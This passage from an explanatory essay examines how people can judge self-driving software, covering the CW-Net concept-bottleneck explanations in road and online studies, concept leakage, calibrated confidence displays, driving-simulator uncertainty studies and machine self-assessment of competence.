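1. A network H condenses the scene s into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
2. A generator G proposes several paths the car could take.
3. A network E combines h with each path, giving zᵢ = E(h, pathᵢ).
4. A final layer R gives each path a score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ).

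The car follows the path with the highest score. A high score means the path resembles what a human driver would do in that situation. The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a scoring rule that ranks the paths people took above the alternatives.

An engineer can inspect the scores, but the numbers in zᵢ have no names, so the scores don't explain why one path won. CW-Net replaces the final layer R with two new parts. A concept classifier C turns zᵢ into a score for each named concept, and a new layer R′ scores the path from those concepts alone:

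cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Researchers call this kind of network a concept bottleneck model. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that it first predicts concepts from its input and then predicts the outcome from those concepts. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024) had already applied the idea to predicting a vehicle's control commands. CW-Net adds the bottleneck to an already trained planner. C and R′ learn together from scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and from the paths that the original planner chose, while the rest of the planner stays frozen.

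Suppose that the car is approaching a cyclist and a parked van and considers two paths. There are three concepts, and R′ is a simple weighted sum:

r′ = stopped vehicle − other vehicle + 3 × cyclist

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Slow down | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The car slows down, and the dashboard shows the concepts for the winning path, including "close to cyclist" at 80%. If the classifier had missed the cyclist and given both paths 0.01 for that concept, the scores would have been 0.33 for keeping speed and 0.03 for slowing down, and the car would have kept its speed. The cyclist score therefore helps cause the decision, whereas removing a probe would not change the driving.

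Making a planner decide through a few named concepts could easily worsen its driving. Kenny and colleagues checked this on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, in simulations where the car followed the planner's paths. Adding CW-Net changed the planner's results by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge but rather weak at setting off from a stop. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes it as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which made it useful for testing explanations of bad driving.

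### Parked cars and a traffic cone

The road tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver was at the wheel, and an engineer and a researcher were also in the car. The dashboard showed the concept percentages and a map with the detected objects and the planned path in green.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the reason, but the display showed a high percentage for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car away from them and switched the automation back on. The percentage fell and the car drove on, as expected from the display.

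In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although the lane ahead was empty. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They aligned the recordings with and without the cone and measured the distance between the curves. It was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

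The cone test is cleaner because it changed only the suspected cause. Moving the car away from the parked vehicles also changed its position on the road, which might have affected the planner in some other way. A display of detected objects would have been little help in either test. It would have shown the parked cars in the right places without indicating that they mattered, and it would presumably have shown an empty lane beside the cone.

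The concepts gave the driver a better guess to test, but they did not provide a full explanation. CW-Net can show that a situation resembles scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not which feature of the empty lane caused the resemblance. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining it with their earlier method, PW-Net, which explains a decision by comparing the situation with particular example scenes.

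### The cyclist that the planner ignored

In the remaining test, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on the automation at whatever speed felt safe. The cyclist was crossing, swaying or standing still, and the car reliably stopped. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the driver assumed the car stopped because it had detected the cyclist.

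However, "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout every test. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on the automation at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and separate hand-written rules had overridden it and stopped the car.

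| What the driver could observe | Natural conclusion | What the later analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| The perception software had detected the cyclist | The planner takes the cyclist into account | The planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists |
| The car stopped | The planner handles cyclists safely | Backup rules overruled an unsafe path |
| "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The planner may be ignoring the cyclist | It was |

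A driver who saw the cyclist drawn correctly on the map and then felt the car stop would have become more confident in a planner that had been about to hit someone. Both observations were accurate, and they seemed to confirm each other. In terms of the four premises, the screen showed what the perception software represented, but the planner didn't act on it, and the safe stop hid that failure.

Even when the backup works and nobody is in danger, the driver's beliefs about why the car stopped matter because they affect what the driver expects in other conditions. Suppose the backup starts braking 15 metres from a cyclist, at 8 m/s². A car travelling at 14 m/s stops in about 12 metres. At 17 m/s (about 60 km/h), it would need 18 metres and would hit the cyclist at 7 m/s. A driver who thought the planner was slowing down for cyclists would have no reason to expect this small increase in speed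 to cause a collision. Real backup systems can start braking earlier at higher speeds, but they also have limits.

The driver would also overestimate the protection. If the planner and the backup each failed with 1 cyclist in 100, and their failures were independent, both would fail with 1 in 10,000. If the planner ignores cyclists, only the backup protects them, and the car hits 1 in 100. The driver could watch dozens of safe stops without noticing the difference.

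The low percentage was a good reason for suspicion, but it didn't prove that the planner was ignoring cyclists. In the preprint's tests on recorded scenes, the classifier found 77% of the labelled concepts that were present, averaged across concepts. Suppose a driver is 95% sure that the planner takes cyclists into account. The cyclist score will be low in 23% of tests if it does and in 99% if it doesn't. One low score should reduce the driver's confidence to about 82%, and three independent ones to about 19%.

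The real readings were not independent, because a classifier generally bad at recognising cyclists would give a low score every time. Kenny and colleagues say the score may have been low because there were too few training scenes with cyclists. Someone had to examine the planner to confirm what was wrong.

The dashboard may also have shown a more direct warning. It drew the planned path as a green line on the same map as the detected objects. If that line was the planner's own choice, it should have run straight through the stationary cyclist. A coming collision with a moving cyclist would have been harder to see, because two paths can cross safely if the car and the cyclist reach the crossing point at different times. The preprint doesn't compare the concepts with this simpler cue, so the test doesn't show how much the concepts added to an ordinary display of objects and planned path.

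### How far the explanations are faithful

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This holds for the planner's choice of path, but other parts of the system can also stop the car. In the cyclist test in the same article, for example, the backup rules did the braking. A message that the backup was braking would have alerted the driver on the first run that something was wrong.

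The causal claim also doesn't cover all three tests. In the test near the parked cars, the researchers used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and had no part in choosing the path. The concept score in that test was only a probe's reading, so the result depends on what happened when the driver moved the car.

Even in the main design, the concepts explain the planner with CW-Net added, which may not work the same way as the original planner it imitates. At some junctions, the original might slow down for pedestrians, while the modified planner slows down because its new scoring layer gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a high score. Both would choose the same path, but the explanation would be true only of the modified planner. This hardly matters to the driver if a company puts the modified planner in its cars, but it would matter if the company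 kept the original in charge and used CW-Net only to explain it.

An explanation can be faithful to the planner's decision and still describe the street wrongly. In the preprint's tests on recorded scenes, average precision was 23%, meaning that the labels confirmed fewer than one in four of the concepts the classifier reported. At the average precision and recall, the classifier would report a stopped vehicle ahead in 77 of 100 scenes that had one, and in about 258 scenes that had none. MIT News describes the explanations as accurate and says that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples. But The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors.

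A false concept can still help a driver because it reveals the software's mistake, like the pedestrian drawn for a shadow in the earlier example. In the road tests, the car tended to slow down when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%. A concept could therefore help a driver predict the car's next move even when it described the street inaccurately.

But a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem known as leakage. Havasi and colleagues start from a finding that concept bottleneck models predict better when their final part learns from concept probabilities instead of true concept labels. A true label is only yes or no, but a probability can be 0.80 or 0.83, and a network can learn to use that small difference to encode other information, such as whether the road is wet.

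There are two reasons to expect leakage in CW-Net. First, C and R′ are trained together, partly to copy the original planner's choices, so training favours any score that helps with the copying, whatever its label. Second, R′ has to choose between paths in the same scene, which it couldn't do if the classifier recorded only the type of scene and gave every path identical scores. Some concepts can properly differ between paths, since swinging wide leaves the car farther from a cyclist. But a path that brakes gently and one that brakes hard both approach the stopped vehicle, so to choose between them, R′ has to use differences that the words "approaching stopped vehicle" don't describe.

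The percentages on the dashboard may also omit some of what R′ uses. In the preprint's formulas, R′ receives raw scores, which the software converts to percentages for display. With the usual conversion for a single concept, a rise in the raw score from −8 to −5 changes the display from 0.03% to 0.7%, and a driver would read both as zero. A rise from 0 to 3 changes it from 50% to 95%. If R′ is a weighted sum of the raw scores, both rises affect the choice of path equally.

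Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner in the cone test falsely detected a stopped vehicle, but leakage offers another interpretation. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause. However, the concept score might have come to mean something closer to "about to brake", in which case the planner might not have represented a vehicle at all. The display would still help the driver predict the stop, but an engineer could waste a lot of time looking for a false vehicle detection.

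Engineers could measure how much this matters by rounding every concept to the nearest ten percentage points before R′ receives it and counting how often the chosen path changes. If the path rarely changed, the decisions would depend mainly on differences a driver can read. If it often changed, the driver would be missing much of the reason for the decisions, even though the concepts would still cause them.

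### The online studies

The road tests involved very few people, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the same three situations online for 120 participants. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each event, and the control group received a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to read. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief, for example that the cone had made the car stop.

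Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, very large for a study of this kind. Ratings also varied more in the CW-Net group (standard deviation 1.63, against 0.89), so the explanations probably persuaded some people much more than others.

This is good evidence that people without special training can understand the concepts and will revise a belief because of them. It is much weaker evidence that they can tell correct beliefs from incorrect ones, because the driver's belief was wrong every time. A participant who rejected whatever the driver thought would have scored best. To test this, the study would have needed some events in which the driver was right, such as a car that did stop for a cone.

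The Nature version adds studies of whether people can predict what a car will do. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, on situation awareness, compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. It had 99 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. Speed and steering are a demanding comparison because falling speed is already a strong hint that the car is about to stop. But the comparison doesn't show whether the concepts work better than the picture of detected objects and the planned path that most cars with displays offer.

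MIT News reports that the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas roads. According to The Rundown, a person was driving in the recordings for the 99-person study, so the concept scores had no effect on how the car moved. If participants were predicting that movement, the concepts must have helped by describing the situation, and a classifier with no influence on any planner could have helped just as much. The study would then support displaying readable concepts, but not the extra work of making a planner decide through them.

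### From predicting incidents to judging competence

A correct prediction of the car's behavior would not have exposed the problem with the cyclist. A driver who wrongly believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account would have correctly predicted that the car would stop, and so would a driver who knew about the backup. The agreement ratings in the preprint can distinguish these two drivers, but a prediction test can't unless it also includes conditions in which their beliefs lead to different predictions, such as a higher speed.

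The choice of incidents also limits what the road tests can show. Kenny and colleagues present the incidents as notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a new method, but it doesn't show how often the concepts would mislead a driver, which could be fairly often given their precision of 23%. If the concepts corrected 30 mistaken beliefs in 1,000 stops and created 40 new ones, a researcher could still pick three impressive examples from the 30. A fair test would sample stops at random, including routine ones.

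Still, the driver in the cyclist test learned that the planner couldn't be relied on with cyclists, which neither the car's behaviour nor an accurate picture of its surroundings would have revealed. This concerns a whole class of situations, so it is closer to a judgement of competence than a correct guess about one stop is. It also made the driver more cautious about a planner that deserved less trust.

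The display could reveal this gap only because the designers had included a concept for cyclists. Without one, there would have been no low reading to notice. Nor would the display reveal a similar gap for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, or for a utility pole in an alley, unless someone had thought to label such scenes. MIT News says that future versions could cover more concepts, but designers are least likely to have a concept for the faults that are hardest to foresee.

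A driver would also have to notice a number that stays low, which is harder than noticing one that rises. The safety driver took several runs to notice the low number, even on a private site with a researcher directing the tests. According to The Rundown, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that displays in production cars must not distract people. In ordinary traffic, a driver four seconds from a cyclist could hardly read a percentage, notice that it was too low and work out why.

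Engineers have more time and don't need to watch the dashboard. They could search recorded drives for every scene in which the perception software listed a cyclist near the car's path but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. If the planner had no inputs for cyclists, the search would return thousands of scenes instead of a few, and the engineers could find the fault before a safety driver discovered it by approaching a cyclist.

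## Showing confidence and known limits instead of the scene

CW-Net's percentages showed what influenced the planner, so the driver still had to judge whether the car would handle the cyclist safely. A more direct display would show the estimated chance that the car will pass the cyclist safely without help.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach because people's usual way of judging one another doesn't work on machines. Someone who watches a person do one task can guess fairly well what else that person can do. Automated systems often succeed and fail in quite different ways from people, so a similar guess about a machine may be badly wrong.

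### Objects, outcomes and conditions

A display that shows uncertainty might label a shape on the road "60% likely to be a cyclist". A viewer can't judge from that label how well the car will drive. A car that can't distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian may slow down for either. A car can also detect a utility pole with complete certainty and still hit it because its software gave the pole a low damage score.

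A display of predicted success shows how likely the system is to achieve an outcome, such as "97% likely to pass this cyclist safely". Someone first has to define success. If it only means avoiding a collision, passing 30 centimetres from the handlebars counts as success. Israelsen and colleagues therefore have a person set the standard for success that the system uses in its estimate.

A list of known limits names conditions in which the system does badly, such as heavy rain. The driver can read it before setting off and can see the rain through the windscreen, but has to remember the list when those conditions arise. Like CW-Net's concepts, the list can cover only problems that someone has already thought of.

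One display can combine several of these messages. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives an example in which a robot has to put a drink can in a basket. The text includes an estimate that the robot will succeed three times in five, a warning that it may drop the can and miss the basket, and its record on a similar task, moving an aubergine from a sink to a pot, where it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

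### Calibrated probabilities

A system's stated probabilities are calibrated if the events happen as often as stated:

P(success | stated probability is p) = p

To check this, engineers group past situations by stated probability and count the successes in each group. In the invented example below, a car states a probability before every difficult situation, and the engineers collected 1,000 situations at each of three probabilities. Twenty of each 1,000 were in dense fog.

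| Stated probability | Successes in all 1,000 | In 980 without fog | In 20 with fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 (60%) | 592 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| 80% | 800 (80%) | 790 (81%) | 10 (50%) |
| 95% | 950 (95%) | 938 (96%) | 12 (60%) |

The car is perfectly calibrated over all the situations, but in fog it succeeds only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. Fog is too rare to affect the totals much. The engineers could easily miss the problem even if they looked for it, because chance alone would typically move a rate based on 20 situations by about 11 percentage points.

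Calibration is most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions because engineers have few outcomes from them. Engineers commonly use past outcomes to estimate the success rate for each value of an internal signal, such as how strongly the network prefers one action. These estimates stay accurate only while the signal keeps the same relation to success. If fog hides a cyclist completely, the network may produce the same signal as it would on an empty road, and the stated probability of success will be just as high.

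Some systems separately measure how familiar a case is. The skin-lesion program that Ventura and colleagues used gives a melanoma score and a reliability score, which depends on how closely the network's processing of an image matches its processing of training images. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of 11. The low reliability score is a reason to doubt the melanoma score, but it doesn't measure how often the program is right in unfamiliar cases.

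A calibrated probability supports the global judgement but not necessarily the local one. A car that handles 950 of every 1,000 difficult situations would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed 95% every time. Suppose it instead displays 99% in 900 situations and 59% in the other 100, and both figures are correct. Then 41 of the 50 failures occur in the 100 situations marked 59%. A driver who took over in those situations would catch 82% of the failures and intervene needlessly in about 6% of the situations the car would have handled. The driver's d′ would be 2.45, compared with 1.53 for the better display in the earlier example.

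The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The car that always displays 95% scores 0.048, and the car that separates easy from difficult situations scores 0.033.

### Uncertainty displays in driving simulators

Two studies from 2013 tested simple uncertainty displays in cars. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression when the situation was unclear, and Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson used a row of seven bars. According to the summary in *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the face kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing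 other things, but took over driving faster than drivers without them.

Colley and colleagues (2026) point out that the face raised trust while the bars lowered it. Both displays helped drivers take over, so the change in average trust was a poor guide to whether a display was useful.

Kunze and colleagues then tested a display with more levels. Thirty-four people sat in a mock-up of a Land Rover for a 20-minute simulated motorway drive at 70 mph. While the car drove itself, they searched for targets on a tablet. For some, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat whose rate ranged from 50 beats per minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog. The panel flashed red whenever the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car sounded an alarm seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, and the driver had to take over.

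| Average result | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |

The difference in reaction time could be chance, but the drivers with the heartbeat clearly avoided the vehicle more safely and smoothly. They had probably noticed more before the alarm, because they watched the road more and the tablet less as the fog thickened. Their trust ratings also fell with visibility, while the other group's did not change with the fog. This is better evidence of resolution than most studies of car displays provide.

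The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the alarm and reported more effort. They completed fewer searches than the other group even in clear weather, and they disliked having to keep checking for changes.

But the experiment tested an ideal signal. The researchers calculated the heart rate directly from the density of the fog, so it was never wrong, and the only failure came when the heart rate was highest. A real system could report low uncertainty just before a failure, or high uncertainty so often that drivers stopped paying attention. Both groups could also see the fog. The heartbeat may have helped mainly by making clear that fog was a problem for the car. If so, a sentence of advice before the drive might have worked as well without the extra glances, but no group received only that advice.

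### Uncertain paths and flickering detections

Kunze's drivers had a single figure for the whole system. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) tested displays that showed the uncertainty of individual predictions by drawing the expected paths of vehicles on the road. In the first online study, 280 people each watched one version of a two-minute simulated ride. The paths were single lines, double lines or widening cones, and some changed from blue to red or faded out as the prediction became less certain. None of the 12 designs differed reliably from a ride without paths in trust, perceived safety or mental workload.

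For the second study, the researchers filmed a real drive of almost seven minutes and ran a real prediction network on the recorded sensor data. They drew the car's planned path and other vehicles' predicted paths as lines that changed from blue to red. The 238 viewers saw the planned path, the predicted paths, both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the planned path and 3.41 without it. Viewers who saw the predicted paths rated the car's steering at 5.93 out of 7, compared with 5.51 for those who didn't.

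A person drove the car during filming, so the steering was the same in every version and did not depend on the predictions. The network had a miss rate of 63% on a standard test, yet seeing its predictions didn't reliably change how well viewers thought the car predicted other vehicles' paths. Every path in the second study used the colours, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty information made a difference. The abstract reports that the predictions improved perceived safety, but the results section reports no significant effect. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating calibration would require measuring the automation's capability and comparing different levels of it.

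People may need more than one ride to learn what a display means. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people two eight-minute films a day for three days to simulate commuting in an automated car. Real networks supplied the coloured overlays and pedestrian icons, as in Colley and colleagues' 2022 experiment. The display gave no probabilities, so viewers had to infer the uncertainty from misplaced colours, wrong labels and flickering icons.

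Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety also rose. But as in the interpreter study, everyone saw the display, so some of the rise may have come from taking six rides without an accident. The study also didn't measure how much trust the networks deserved.

Of the 25 people who wrote comments, ten said that errors undermined their trust. One noticed that the display had marked a statue as a person, and another that it had missed several people at a bus stop. Nine complained about clutter or flicker, and one reported headaches. A separate confidence figure would let designers reduce the flicker without hiding the system's uncertainty.

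### Telling people about known limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether warning people in advance improves their judgement. They divided 418 participants into five groups and introduced the skin-lesion program differently to each. One group saw no example outputs. Three groups saw confident outputs, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the program's output a great deal.

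Showing people confident or unconfident examples made no difference to their trust. The warning had some effect. The researchers compared people's case-by-case trust with six measures of the program's performance, and the group with the warning differed reliably from the group without examples on three of them. For people's estimates of the program's accuracy, the two groups differed reliably on four. The paper's abstract describes the effect as reliable, but its discussion calls it inconsistent, which fits these results better.

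The warning may have been hard to use, since participants had no way to tell whether a small change to a particular photograph would have altered the output. A warning that a car does badly in fog would be easier to use, because the driver can see when there is fog.

Participants' judgement also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Ventura and colleagues conclude that which cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction, because the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance and the introduction about 3%. Much of that gap arises because the researchers measured the match as the distance between a person's trust and the program's performance on that person's set, and that distance varies between sets even if everyone gives the same rating. In the trust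 ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

### Machines that estimate their own competence

A system that recognised its own limits could warn the driver when a listed condition occurred, so the driver wouldn't have to remember the list. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes the goal of Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as learning systems that are aware of their own competence.

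*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes the defence company BAE Systems' work for the programme. BAE trained a network to estimate how far a simulated car was from obstacles, using half of a set of 80,000 images that included rain, snow, dusk and night. A second program learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and used them to predict how accurate it would be on a new image. It could report, for example, that the network's estimate of the distance to an embankment might be wrong because of darkness.

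The program also recorded which internal patterns the network usually produced in each condition. If a pattern typical of sunshine appeared in the dark, the network was probably processing the image in an unsuitable way. When the predicted risk of failure was too high, the program could suggest a different action to the operator or the car.

By the programme's second year, BAE's system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected competence. Its performance estimates were 99% accurate when it used everything it had learned about the conditions, but 80% accurate when it had to summarise them as a few combinations. A summary short enough for a driver to read may therefore be noticeably less accurate than the full calculation. Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training images and report no test in types of weather absent from those images, so the figures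 don't show how well the method works in unfamiliar conditions.

Israelsen and colleagues developed a broader method, which they call machine self-confidence. It was designed for systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and how desirable it is. The method gives separate scores for five factors:

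- how good the outcome is likely to be, compared with the standard a person has set
- how good the planning program is at finding a plan
- how well the system's model and data match the real world
- how well its goals match what the user wants
- how well it has done in the past

An earlier paper, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), explains that the system calculates such scores from information it already produces while planning, so experts don't have to rate every possible scenario in advance.

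A delivery robot might score the likely outcome by simulating its trip 1,000 times. If it arrived on time in 930 simulations and the user required 90%, the score would be favourable. But the simulations use the robot's own model of the world. If the model assumes dry roads and the roads are icy, the robot could arrive late most of the time and still predict a 93% chance of being on time. The score for how well the model matches the real world should detect this, and the method would be most useful in such unfamiliar conditions. However, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out calculations only for the likely outcome and the planning program. They describe the other three scores, including the one for real-world match, as posing fundamental difficulties.

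More recent work concerns vision-language-action models that control robots. These models already assign a probability to each possible movement, but it reflects how likely the model is to choose that movement, which may have little to do with whether the task will succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) gives the example of a robot that misses an object with its gripper and carries on with confident movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tracked such probabilities over 500 trials and found that they matched success better towards the middle of a task than at the start or near the end.

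Researchers have tried two remedies. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the robot's controller unchanged and adds a separate estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed. It first learns from successful demonstrations what each stage of a task should look like, then uses a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert departures from that pattern into a probability of success. It can give an estimate before the robot starts and update it as the robot works. *CalVLA* instead retrains the controller so that its confidence is higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at a similar point in the task. This needs no extra detector, but it can change how well the robot does the task, so the researchers have to measure that too.

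### Whether the driver can trust the estimate

An obvious objection to a confidence display is that the driver still has to judge the car's estimate of itself, which may come from the same cameras and network as its picture of the street. If glare hides a cyclist, the driving and the estimate can both fail. Israelsen and colleagues accept that it is generally difficult to tell whether an assessment of competence is correct.

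People seem to act on such estimates. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people worked with a simulated robot that gave informed reports of its own ability, random reports or none. Informed reports raised trust slightly compared with no reports, and people took more or less control of the robot depending on its reports. Relying on the reports this way is sensible when they are good, but it makes a wrong report more dangerous.

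Anyone with enough outcomes can check a stated probability, such as "97% likely to pass the cyclist safely", against how often the car does pass safely. A picture of the cyclist gives them no definite prediction about the car's driving to check. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal that a system is overconfident, even to an inspector who doesn't know how the network works. It also covers faults that a picture can't show, such as a delay before braking, because they affect the outcome too.

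The number of outcomes needed to check a confidence figure depends on the figure. With 100 situations marked 60%, the measured success rate would typically be within about five points of the true one. Confirming a stated 99.9% takes about 3,000 situations without a failure, by the same calculation as for driving records. At 20 situations a day per car, collecting that many would take one driver five months but a fleet of 1,000 cars less than a day. So a manufacturer or regulator can realistically check the high figures, while an individual driver mostly has to rely on others to check them.

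The low figures are harder to check on the road, because if drivers take over whenever the display shows 59%, engineers can't see what the car would have done. They would have to test those situations in a simulator or on a closed course, and repeat the whole check after a software update.

Unfamiliar conditions remain the strongest part of the objection, because no amount of data from clear weather can confirm an estimate made in fog. A manufacturer could partly address this by publishing success rates for each condition, along with the number of situations each rate is based on. The car could then withhold its percentage in conditions with too few recorded situations and ask the driver to take over or slow down. This would work for fog, which a car can often detect, but not for a hidden cyclist on a clear day, when nothing in the car's data is unusual and the display still shows 99%.
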